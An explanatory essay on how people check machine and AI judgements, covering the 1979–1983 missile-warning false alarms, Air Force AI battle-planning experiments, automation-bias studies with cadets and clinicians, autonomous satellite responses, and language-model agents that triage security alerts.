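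The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real orbits. The model covers a single band of altitude and treats every missed deadline as a catastrophic collision. It also assumes that active satellites never hit each other or dead ones, which leaves out the coordination problems of Aeolus and OneWeb. It can't predict whether or when low orbit would reach a tipping point. But if avoidance is approaching its limit, satellites should fail to deal with a growing share of conjunctions. SpaceX reports the number of such failures in its filings, 22 in the latest half-year, but few other operators have to publish a count.

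## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Starlink can respond to every doubtful warning because an unnecessary manoeuvre does little harm. A nuclear-armed state can't treat missile warnings that way, so officers assess each one first, often with only minutes to decide. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet systems reported attacks that were not happening. The systems ran conventional software, not AI, and investigators traced the 1980 alarms to a 46-cent chip. The cases matter because people had to judge a machine's alarm quickly, and because declassified records show what some of them could check.

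### How missile warning works

Infrared satellites usually give the first warning, because they can detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile could have arrived sooner, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two US senators.

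Infrared sensors and radar measure different things, so they rarely produce the same error. Some natural phenomena look like a missile motor in infrared but don't look like a missile on radar. Radar produces other errors. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

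Suppose two types of sensor each falsely report an attack on one day in 100, and their errors are independent. Both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But suppose the data from both also pass through a shared computer, which on one day in 1,000 displays an attack that neither sensor has detected. False attacks apparently confirmed by both sensors will then appear on about 11 days in 10,000, rather than one. The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both began in shared equipment, while the sensors worked normally.

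Four US command posts received the warnings: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, which analysed the data; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other posts.

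Officers discussed doubtful warnings in three kinds of conference call. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences" and another 147 about possible threats to North America. A "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took place four times in that period. The third kind, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

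### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The data came from a simulation that had entered the live system during a test. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes what appeared to be an unmistakable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers could not have dismissed the warning as unrealistic.

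Officers at SAC and the Pentagon doubted the warning because the sensor data did not match NORAD's display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a report that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that the officers noticed discrepancies within a minute. The satellites were working but showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. Direct lines from the sensors let the officers make this comparison. Brown said they established in under six minutes that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

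By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president about a system he was responsible for.

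Early press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion because test software had somehow sent the simulation to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it.

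Brown told Carter that a repeat was now impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data entered the system as real data twice more, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). A general was monitoring the test both times. NORAD then got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

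### June 1980: random twos

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a component that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation. The next failure, in the early hours of 3 June, lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear-forces researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs it from official accounts, which differ slightly on the times.

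| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
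| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers at all four posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. At one point, a display showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data took another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD could therefore correctly report no sign of an attack while being unable to see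 the false warnings it was sending to everyone else.

The senators concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machine's error. They said the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and the timings support him, since the Pacific command post took off eleven minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. The officers had a checklist for responding to an attack but none for handling warning data they didn't believe. SAC's first reaction is easier to defend, because starting engines is reversible and the bombers would have had very little time to escape a real attack.

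NORAD then added software meant to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, and the software missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again, even though the command posts knew the system had been producing false warnings. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display and 13 minutes after the missile display conference ended.

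The later changes dealt with the design as well as the component. NORAD removed missile counts from its line checks and added a display of what it was sending to other posts. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. The explanation of the fault was incomplete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and random twos don't explain the 9,000 missiles displayed in Maryland or the six displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped.

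### September 1983: what Petrov decided

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more, which it classified as a missile attack. It reported five missiles in all, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes Petrov's description of a siren and a big red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it.

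The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the picture from the satellites' sensors, which didn't confirm a launch, as Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. This was a weaker check than the Americans had, because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm and so could expose a computer error but not a sensor error. Soviet radars couldn't yet confirm the alarm, because they would detect an attack only later. A commission reportedly found that the computer's software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting.

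Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and expected a real one to involve far more missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and he knew that it gave false alarms. These were sensible reasons, but the number of missiles would not have helped anyone recognize the American alarm of 1979 as false, because that alarm showed a massive attack.

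Accounts disagree about what Petrov did next. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. According to Podvig, the system sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov reported that he believed it was false. In Podvig's account, several steps still stood between the alarm and a launch:

1. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would normally assess the alarm.
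2. The General Staff would arrange a call with the political and military leadership, probably including the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. They could issue a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch.
4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
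5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide against it.

Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig describes the procedure in more detail, but he says that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He found no evidence that the higher command posts were about to accept the alarm as real, but with so few records, that is only weak evidence that they weren't. It isn't known what the military changed after the commission reported.

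Petrov gave his superiors a correct assessment that contradicted the computer, without knowing how they would react to it or to the computer's warning. The popular story that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably wrong.

### How much was luck

These alarms are weak evidence that human judgement works, though people often cite them for that purpose. The sample is biased, because if an officer had accepted a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to cite the case. It is also small. Even if officers had only a 47% chance of handling each of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 correctly, they would have got all four right about one time in twenty. And since none of the warnings was a real attack, an officer who dismissed every one would have had a perfect record, as would a security analyst who closed every alert unread during a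 period without attacks.

The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether officers would recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have coped with an attack that began with false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the American alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Accounts that rely on memory can be hard to date. In a well-known story, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by telephone at 3 a.m. that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200, and was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball, who updated his article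 after further declassification, dates it to June 1980. The missile numbers look more like those of the June alarm, but the exercise tape usually given as the cause belongs to the November one.

In 1979 and 1980, officers relied on method and not just luck, comparing the warning with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. In a lesser-known Soviet case from the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed the order, and the rest recognised the mistake. The evidence for checking independent sensor data is stronger than the evidence for relying on officers' intuition, which worked in 1983 partly because the false attack was so small.

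### AI in missile warning today

The US Space Force now uses AI for missile warning. Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, describes three tiers of tools: general-purpose models, tools for particular professions, and custom applications for particular missions. The last tier includes decision-support systems that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats. Edwards gives no error rates for these systems and doesn't explain what operators can check for themselves. Bartley Stewart, a Space Force data and AI officer, said that AI can speed up responses, reduce mental load and increase confidence in the data, but greater confidence is an improvement only if the data are reliable.

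In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the series that had correctly shown no launches in 1979, and it is preparing to introduce a new system, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig imagines the same incident with an AI's assessment on the screen instead of random numbers. An officer could still telephone NORAD, but the call might not settle whether the warning was real if NORAD didn't know how the AI had reached its conclusion. The random twos looked wrong, but an AI's mistake could look as convincing as the 1979 simulation. Podvig also thinks the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems helped prevent escalation, because operators expected malfunctions. More accurate software should cause fewer false alarms, but operators would have less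 reason to doubt those that remained.

### Pledges on human control

In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed removing people from the launch decision by letting a reserve command post order a launch automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea had too little support and that the system never operated this way.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge is broader, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes missile warning. But it would still allow an AI to identify the threat as long as people remained involved, as they were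 throughout the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Neither pledge guarantees that the people involved will have separate sensor data or enough time to use it.

The time available depends on when a state is prepared to launch. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use once there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking, before any have landed, though Podvig suspects this may be meant partly to keep opponents uncertain. Kimball wants all nuclear states to rule out nuclear use until they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their own territory. He argues that enough American and Russian weapons would survive even a massive attack to retaliate. Under this rule, leaders would have evidence independent of the warning system, but only after the first weapons had landed.

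## Experiments with military staff who take advice from AI

The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 show how a few crews handled a few mistakes, while in an experiment, researchers can give many people the same bad advice and count how many notice. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in which AI tools propose battle plans, and Space Force personnel joined the teams in 2026. The published results mostly cover the tools' speed and accuracy, so the evidence on how well people check AI advice comes from other studies, including one with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

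### Thousands of options in an hour

The Air Force calls its series of experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A training squadron hosts it at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from private companies, have about two weeks to build a tool and test it with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers first work through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. They have had some practice by the second scenario, which may explain part of the improvement.

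The DASH 2 wargame in July 2025 covered one small part of battle management, choosing the best available weapon system for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes tools that read an order and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities.

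*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 for each problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single correction to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Staff are unlikely to read 300 options, so the overall share matters less than how often the option at the top of the list was valid, a figure the Air Force hasn't published.

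Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters in September 2025 that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI had produced ten in about eight seconds. (A course of action is a proposed military plan, with the forces, timing and steps it needs.) But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for a cloudy day. Such a plan looks complete, and a reviewer can find the fault only by knowing how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is. Claude thought developers could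 reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks, but he expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

Claude's figures imply that AI produced plans 400 times as fast as people did, while the Air Force estimated 16 times for DASH 2. It is unclear from either account whether the time includes checks by a person. Since people also make bad plans, Claude's complaint is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people.

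### 97% against 48%

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the AI tools had to draw up whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The battle managers took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

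This compares the best of several tools with ordinary staff working under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, listed the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The staff had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered the details. One staff member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and all the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

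The experiment also can't show that the tools have stopped making the mistake Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (made-up AI outputs). But a check for made-up facts could miss a recommendation to use an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, because the weapon is real and only unsuited to the conditions.

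If the 97% holds up in realistic conditions, only about 3% of the tool's plans will be bad before any review. With a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time, reviewers who approve every good plan would have to catch 28 of every 30 bad ones to get the share of bad plans among those they approve that low. Improving the tool can therefore do more good than improving the reviewers. It also makes the reviewers' job harder, because only about one plan in 33 will be bad, and they may have approved dozens in a row before they see it.

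### Space Force personnel join in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH. One recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and the third built a full course of action around the best matches. Different companies' tools ran one after another in the same simulation. For the first time, Space Force personnel, known as Guardians, operated the tools alongside Air Force staff. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that the Guardians also served as expert evaluators, reporting faults in the software's logic to developers sitting behind them.

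One Air Force captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, and could now complete five or six in that time. Some of the gain may come from a week's practice. Linking tools also creates a new risk, because each tool builds on the previous one's results. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. The Air Force has not published error rates for the individual tools or the combination. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that his team was still analysing the data and had only initial trends, which showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

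Another round followed later that month, with a Guardian leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that scientists studied how the work affected the operators and concluded that well-designed tools can free up their attention. Henley gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will make it harder to tell which plans are bad.

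None of these accounts reports how many bad plans the battle managers caught. DASH 3's headline figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people. They exclude plans that people would have approved with the software's help, which are the relevant ones if a person makes the final decision. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance in DASH 2, so it may have some of this information. Researchers could measure how often battle managers catch bad plans by planting known ones among the software's suggestions.

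The official accounts report that trust increased. One lieutenant who had been sceptical said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", and that this had made her trust it more as a starting point. Using the AI this way is sensible, provided that she can find the faults in its plans.

### Cadets, the public and the wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how people respond to bad advice. They compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

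Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten tasks with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The picture showed enough to work out the answer in the five easier tasks, but completely hid one of the three features in the harder ones.

Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and it could be right or wrong. The researchers, who did not use a working AI, varied these conditions at random and gave no advice in some tasks.

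| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier tasks with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
| Switched after advice from a "tested" source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from a source "still in testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

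The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easier tasks with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% cover only the tasks where the advice was wrong. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and views of AI. Their ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In this model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's.

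Differences in skill at the task could also explain the gap. The public scored 52% on the practice questions, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

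The cadets responded much more to how well tested the source was than to whether it was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be. In the experiment, however, the "tested" sources were wrong as often by design as the others, so the label made the cadets more willing to follow advice that was no better. A military that tells its staff a planning tool is 97% accurate should expect a similar effect, whether or not the figure holds in the situation they are facing. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact levels.)

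The paper also reports algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice, in 45.1% of tasks for the public and 44.4% for cadets. It concludes that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. This finding probably results from how the researchers counted. About half of the tasks came with correct advice, so 45% of all tasks is about 90% of the tasks with correct advice. The cadets had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, so in most of these cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The count seems to treat them as having rejected advice they agreed with. Kahn and colleagues do say that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

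The results also don't carry over directly to officers at work. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft, and they saw wrong advice about half the time, far more often than users of a good tool would. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a threat that the software failed to flag.

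The design probably made both groups look better than they would in practice, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is a common remedy for automation bias. A battle manager who starts with a ranked list has no earlier answer of their own to defend.

### Which errors people miss

A much larger experiment shows that reviewers' success depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors of known types:

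| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The last type most resembles the infrared weapon on a cloudy day. The number was in the report, and it looked fine to anyone who hadn't understood the rules. Participants spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so their pace gave no sign that they had sensed a problem.

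Half of the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Overall accuracy matters less in military planning, where approving a bad plan can do much more harm than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a plan also takes much more effort there, since a battle manager may need 19 minutes to make another.

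A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, but people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. The West Point results partly fit this pattern. The cadets were less inclined than the public to believe that AI is more accurate than humans, and they followed bad advice less often. Within that study, however, individual views of AI did not predict who followed bad advice.

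People doing their own jobs may be more careful than online workers, who have little reason to care about emissions tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that found little or none. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts a task outside their own work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a familiar kind of task.

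Medical studies support this only in part. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases participants abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This was no more common under time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

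*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a far stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These were experts doing their normal kind of work, yet the drop was only about 40% smaller for the most experienced. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed, although Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they began with three correct suggestions.

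The battle managers in DASH are experts too, but the tools suggested options outside their expertise. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that the software was valuable because it suggested options he would not have thought of, such as using a satellite instead of a reconnaissance aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The most useful suggestions may therefore be the ones he is least able to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-management programmes, prefers to start with narrow uses, where operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. Operators can then recognise mistakes, though the software will suggest fewer new ideas.

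### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check AI advice more carefully, including explaining the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. In DASH 2, the reasons given with the rankings made battle managers more confident, but nobody can tell whether that confidence was justified without a test using bad rankings.

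It works better to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, at least for single decisions. They can then compare the advice with their own answer and look more closely where the two differ. But this doesn't always work. In an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three measures designed to make people think first did not reduce bias. In the West Point study everyone answered first, and the public still followed wrong advice 18% of the time, by the model's estimate.

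Drawing up a full plan before seeing the AI's also takes time, and a battle manager who does so loses the 19 minutes that the tool was supposed to save. A quicker method would be to list the conditions any plan has to meet, such as the weather, the fuel available and which forces the commander may use, and then check the AI's plan against them.

The software could also state its assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Showing the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance without adding mental load, but participants found another aid more helpful even though it reduced overreliance less. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between such aids. The method should suit military plans, since a line reading "assumes clear skies" would reveal the infrared mistake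 to anyone who checked the weather. It can't help with assumptions that the software fails to list.

Another approach is for the AI to give no advice when it is unsure. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. More false negatives may be acceptable in some jobs, but they would be dangerous for a team watching for attacks on satellites, because each one is a missed attack.

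### Who has time to approve a response in orbit

Some officials think military operations in space are becoming too fast for a person to approve each response. At a conference in late 2024, Kelly Hammett, head of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, which develops and buys technology for the Space Force, said satellites must be able to respond on their own when they detect that they are under threat. "We can't have men in the loop responding to those things", he said, because of the speed and scale involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the remark in *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops*.

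Space Force leaders were mainly interested in space domain awareness, or watching for threats in orbit. General Chance Saltzman, who led the Space Force, said analysts had more data than they could handle and wanted software to show them what was most urgent. Lieutenant General David Miller, who led its operations command, warned that an overloaded analyst picks a favourite source and ignores the rest. He wanted software to combine all the sources and alert operators when a satellite changed its orbit.

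Software can measure a satellite's change of orbit but not the intent behind it. A satellite that approaches another may be inspecting it, practising, or preparing an attack. Because attacks on satellites are so rare, a machine-learning system has almost no real examples to learn from, and nearly all its alarms will be false. Most network alerts are false for the same reason. Having software rank information is a real improvement on an analyst looking at only one favourite source, but the analyst will need some way to sample what the software ranked low and would otherwise go unseen.

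Hammett's argument about speed is strongest for the fastest threats. A laser beam reaches a satellite almost instantly, and a missile from the ground can reach low orbit within minutes. Another satellite may take hours or days to come close, which usually gives a person enough time to decide. This is harder when many satellites approach at once. An official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said that automation had cut the crew for one constellation from 17 people to three. That is efficient on a quiet day, but three people can't assess so many approaches.

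People aren't always the safer choice either. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "respond" means, which Hammett's remarks don't make clear. The case for letting a satellite act without approval is good for protective measures, such as moving away or closing the shutter on a sensor, because a false alarm would lose it some fuel or data. The case is much weaker for jamming or attacking another spacecraft, because a false alarm may then start a conflict. Even protective measures need limits, because an adversary who learned what triggered them could make a satellite dodge until it ran out of fuel.

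Speed is a poor reason to drop the reviewer for battle plans like those in DASH. If software cuts the planning time from 19 minutes to one, adding a five-minute check still saves 13 minutes. Staff could also spend the saved time on more plans, as the captain's team did in MASH, where handling five or six tasks an hour left only ten to twelve minutes for each. Ohlund notes that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace and can only prepare options for a commander who has it.

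Operators can approve a satellite's manoeuvres in advance. Hammett's office was testing software that lets them compare several sequences of manoeuvres, choose one, and upload it at the press of a button. The satellite then carries out the whole sequence without further instructions. Operators have time to review the plan, but they must do so before they know exactly what the satellite will encounter.

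## Language models that sort security alerts

A language model that sorts security alerts can close an alert before any analyst has seen it, whereas the battle managers in the Air Force's experiments could look at each plan before approving it. AI agents built on these models search an organisation's logs, gather evidence and return a verdict with reasons. In one recent test, five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that an attack had set off, while a new design missed 3%. A wrongly closed alert is the error that a security operations centre (SOC) is least likely to notice, because nobody looks at it again.

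### From detector to decision

Suppose a detector flags unusual traffic at a web server with an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". The alert goes into the SOC's searchable central store of logs from across the organisation, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management system). A first-tier analyst then searches for what else happened on the server around that time, such as who logged in and which pages visitors requested.

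The logs contain 286 failed logins for one user. Somebody may be guessing the password, or a forgotten program may still be using an old one. The analyst looks for evidence of which it is, then either closes the alert or escalates it to the second tier.

Analysts sort many alerts each shift, and nearly all turn out to be harmless. The resulting decline in attention and judgement is called alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues measure it by how many alerts never get a decision, how often analysts mistake harmless events for threats, and how far their accuracy falls during a shift. Overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for the ones marked severe, and relying on the detector's severity score. These habits leave blind spots that an attacker can use.

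### The same alert with an AI agent

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, invented this alert and attached it to published logs of an attack on a web server. They then had language models investigate it in a fixed sequence of steps:

1. A standard query summarises half an hour of network records, with the most frequent warnings and the busiest addresses.
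2. A language model reads the alert and the summary. It picks up to four ready-made searches, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in the plain-text logs.
3. Ordinary code runs the searches. It rejects any that would change data and limits each database search to five rows.
4. The model summarises the results and rates its confidence.
5. In a fresh call, the model sees only that summary and answers "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asks for one more round.

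In one run, the model gave the verdict "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9. It cited the 286 failed logins from a single address and advised resetting the user's password. The conclusion was right, but the address was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. The log therefore didn't show where the attempts came from, and blocking that address would not have stopped the attacker. A reviewer who knows networks would see this at once, but just checking that the 286 failures were in the log would not reveal it.

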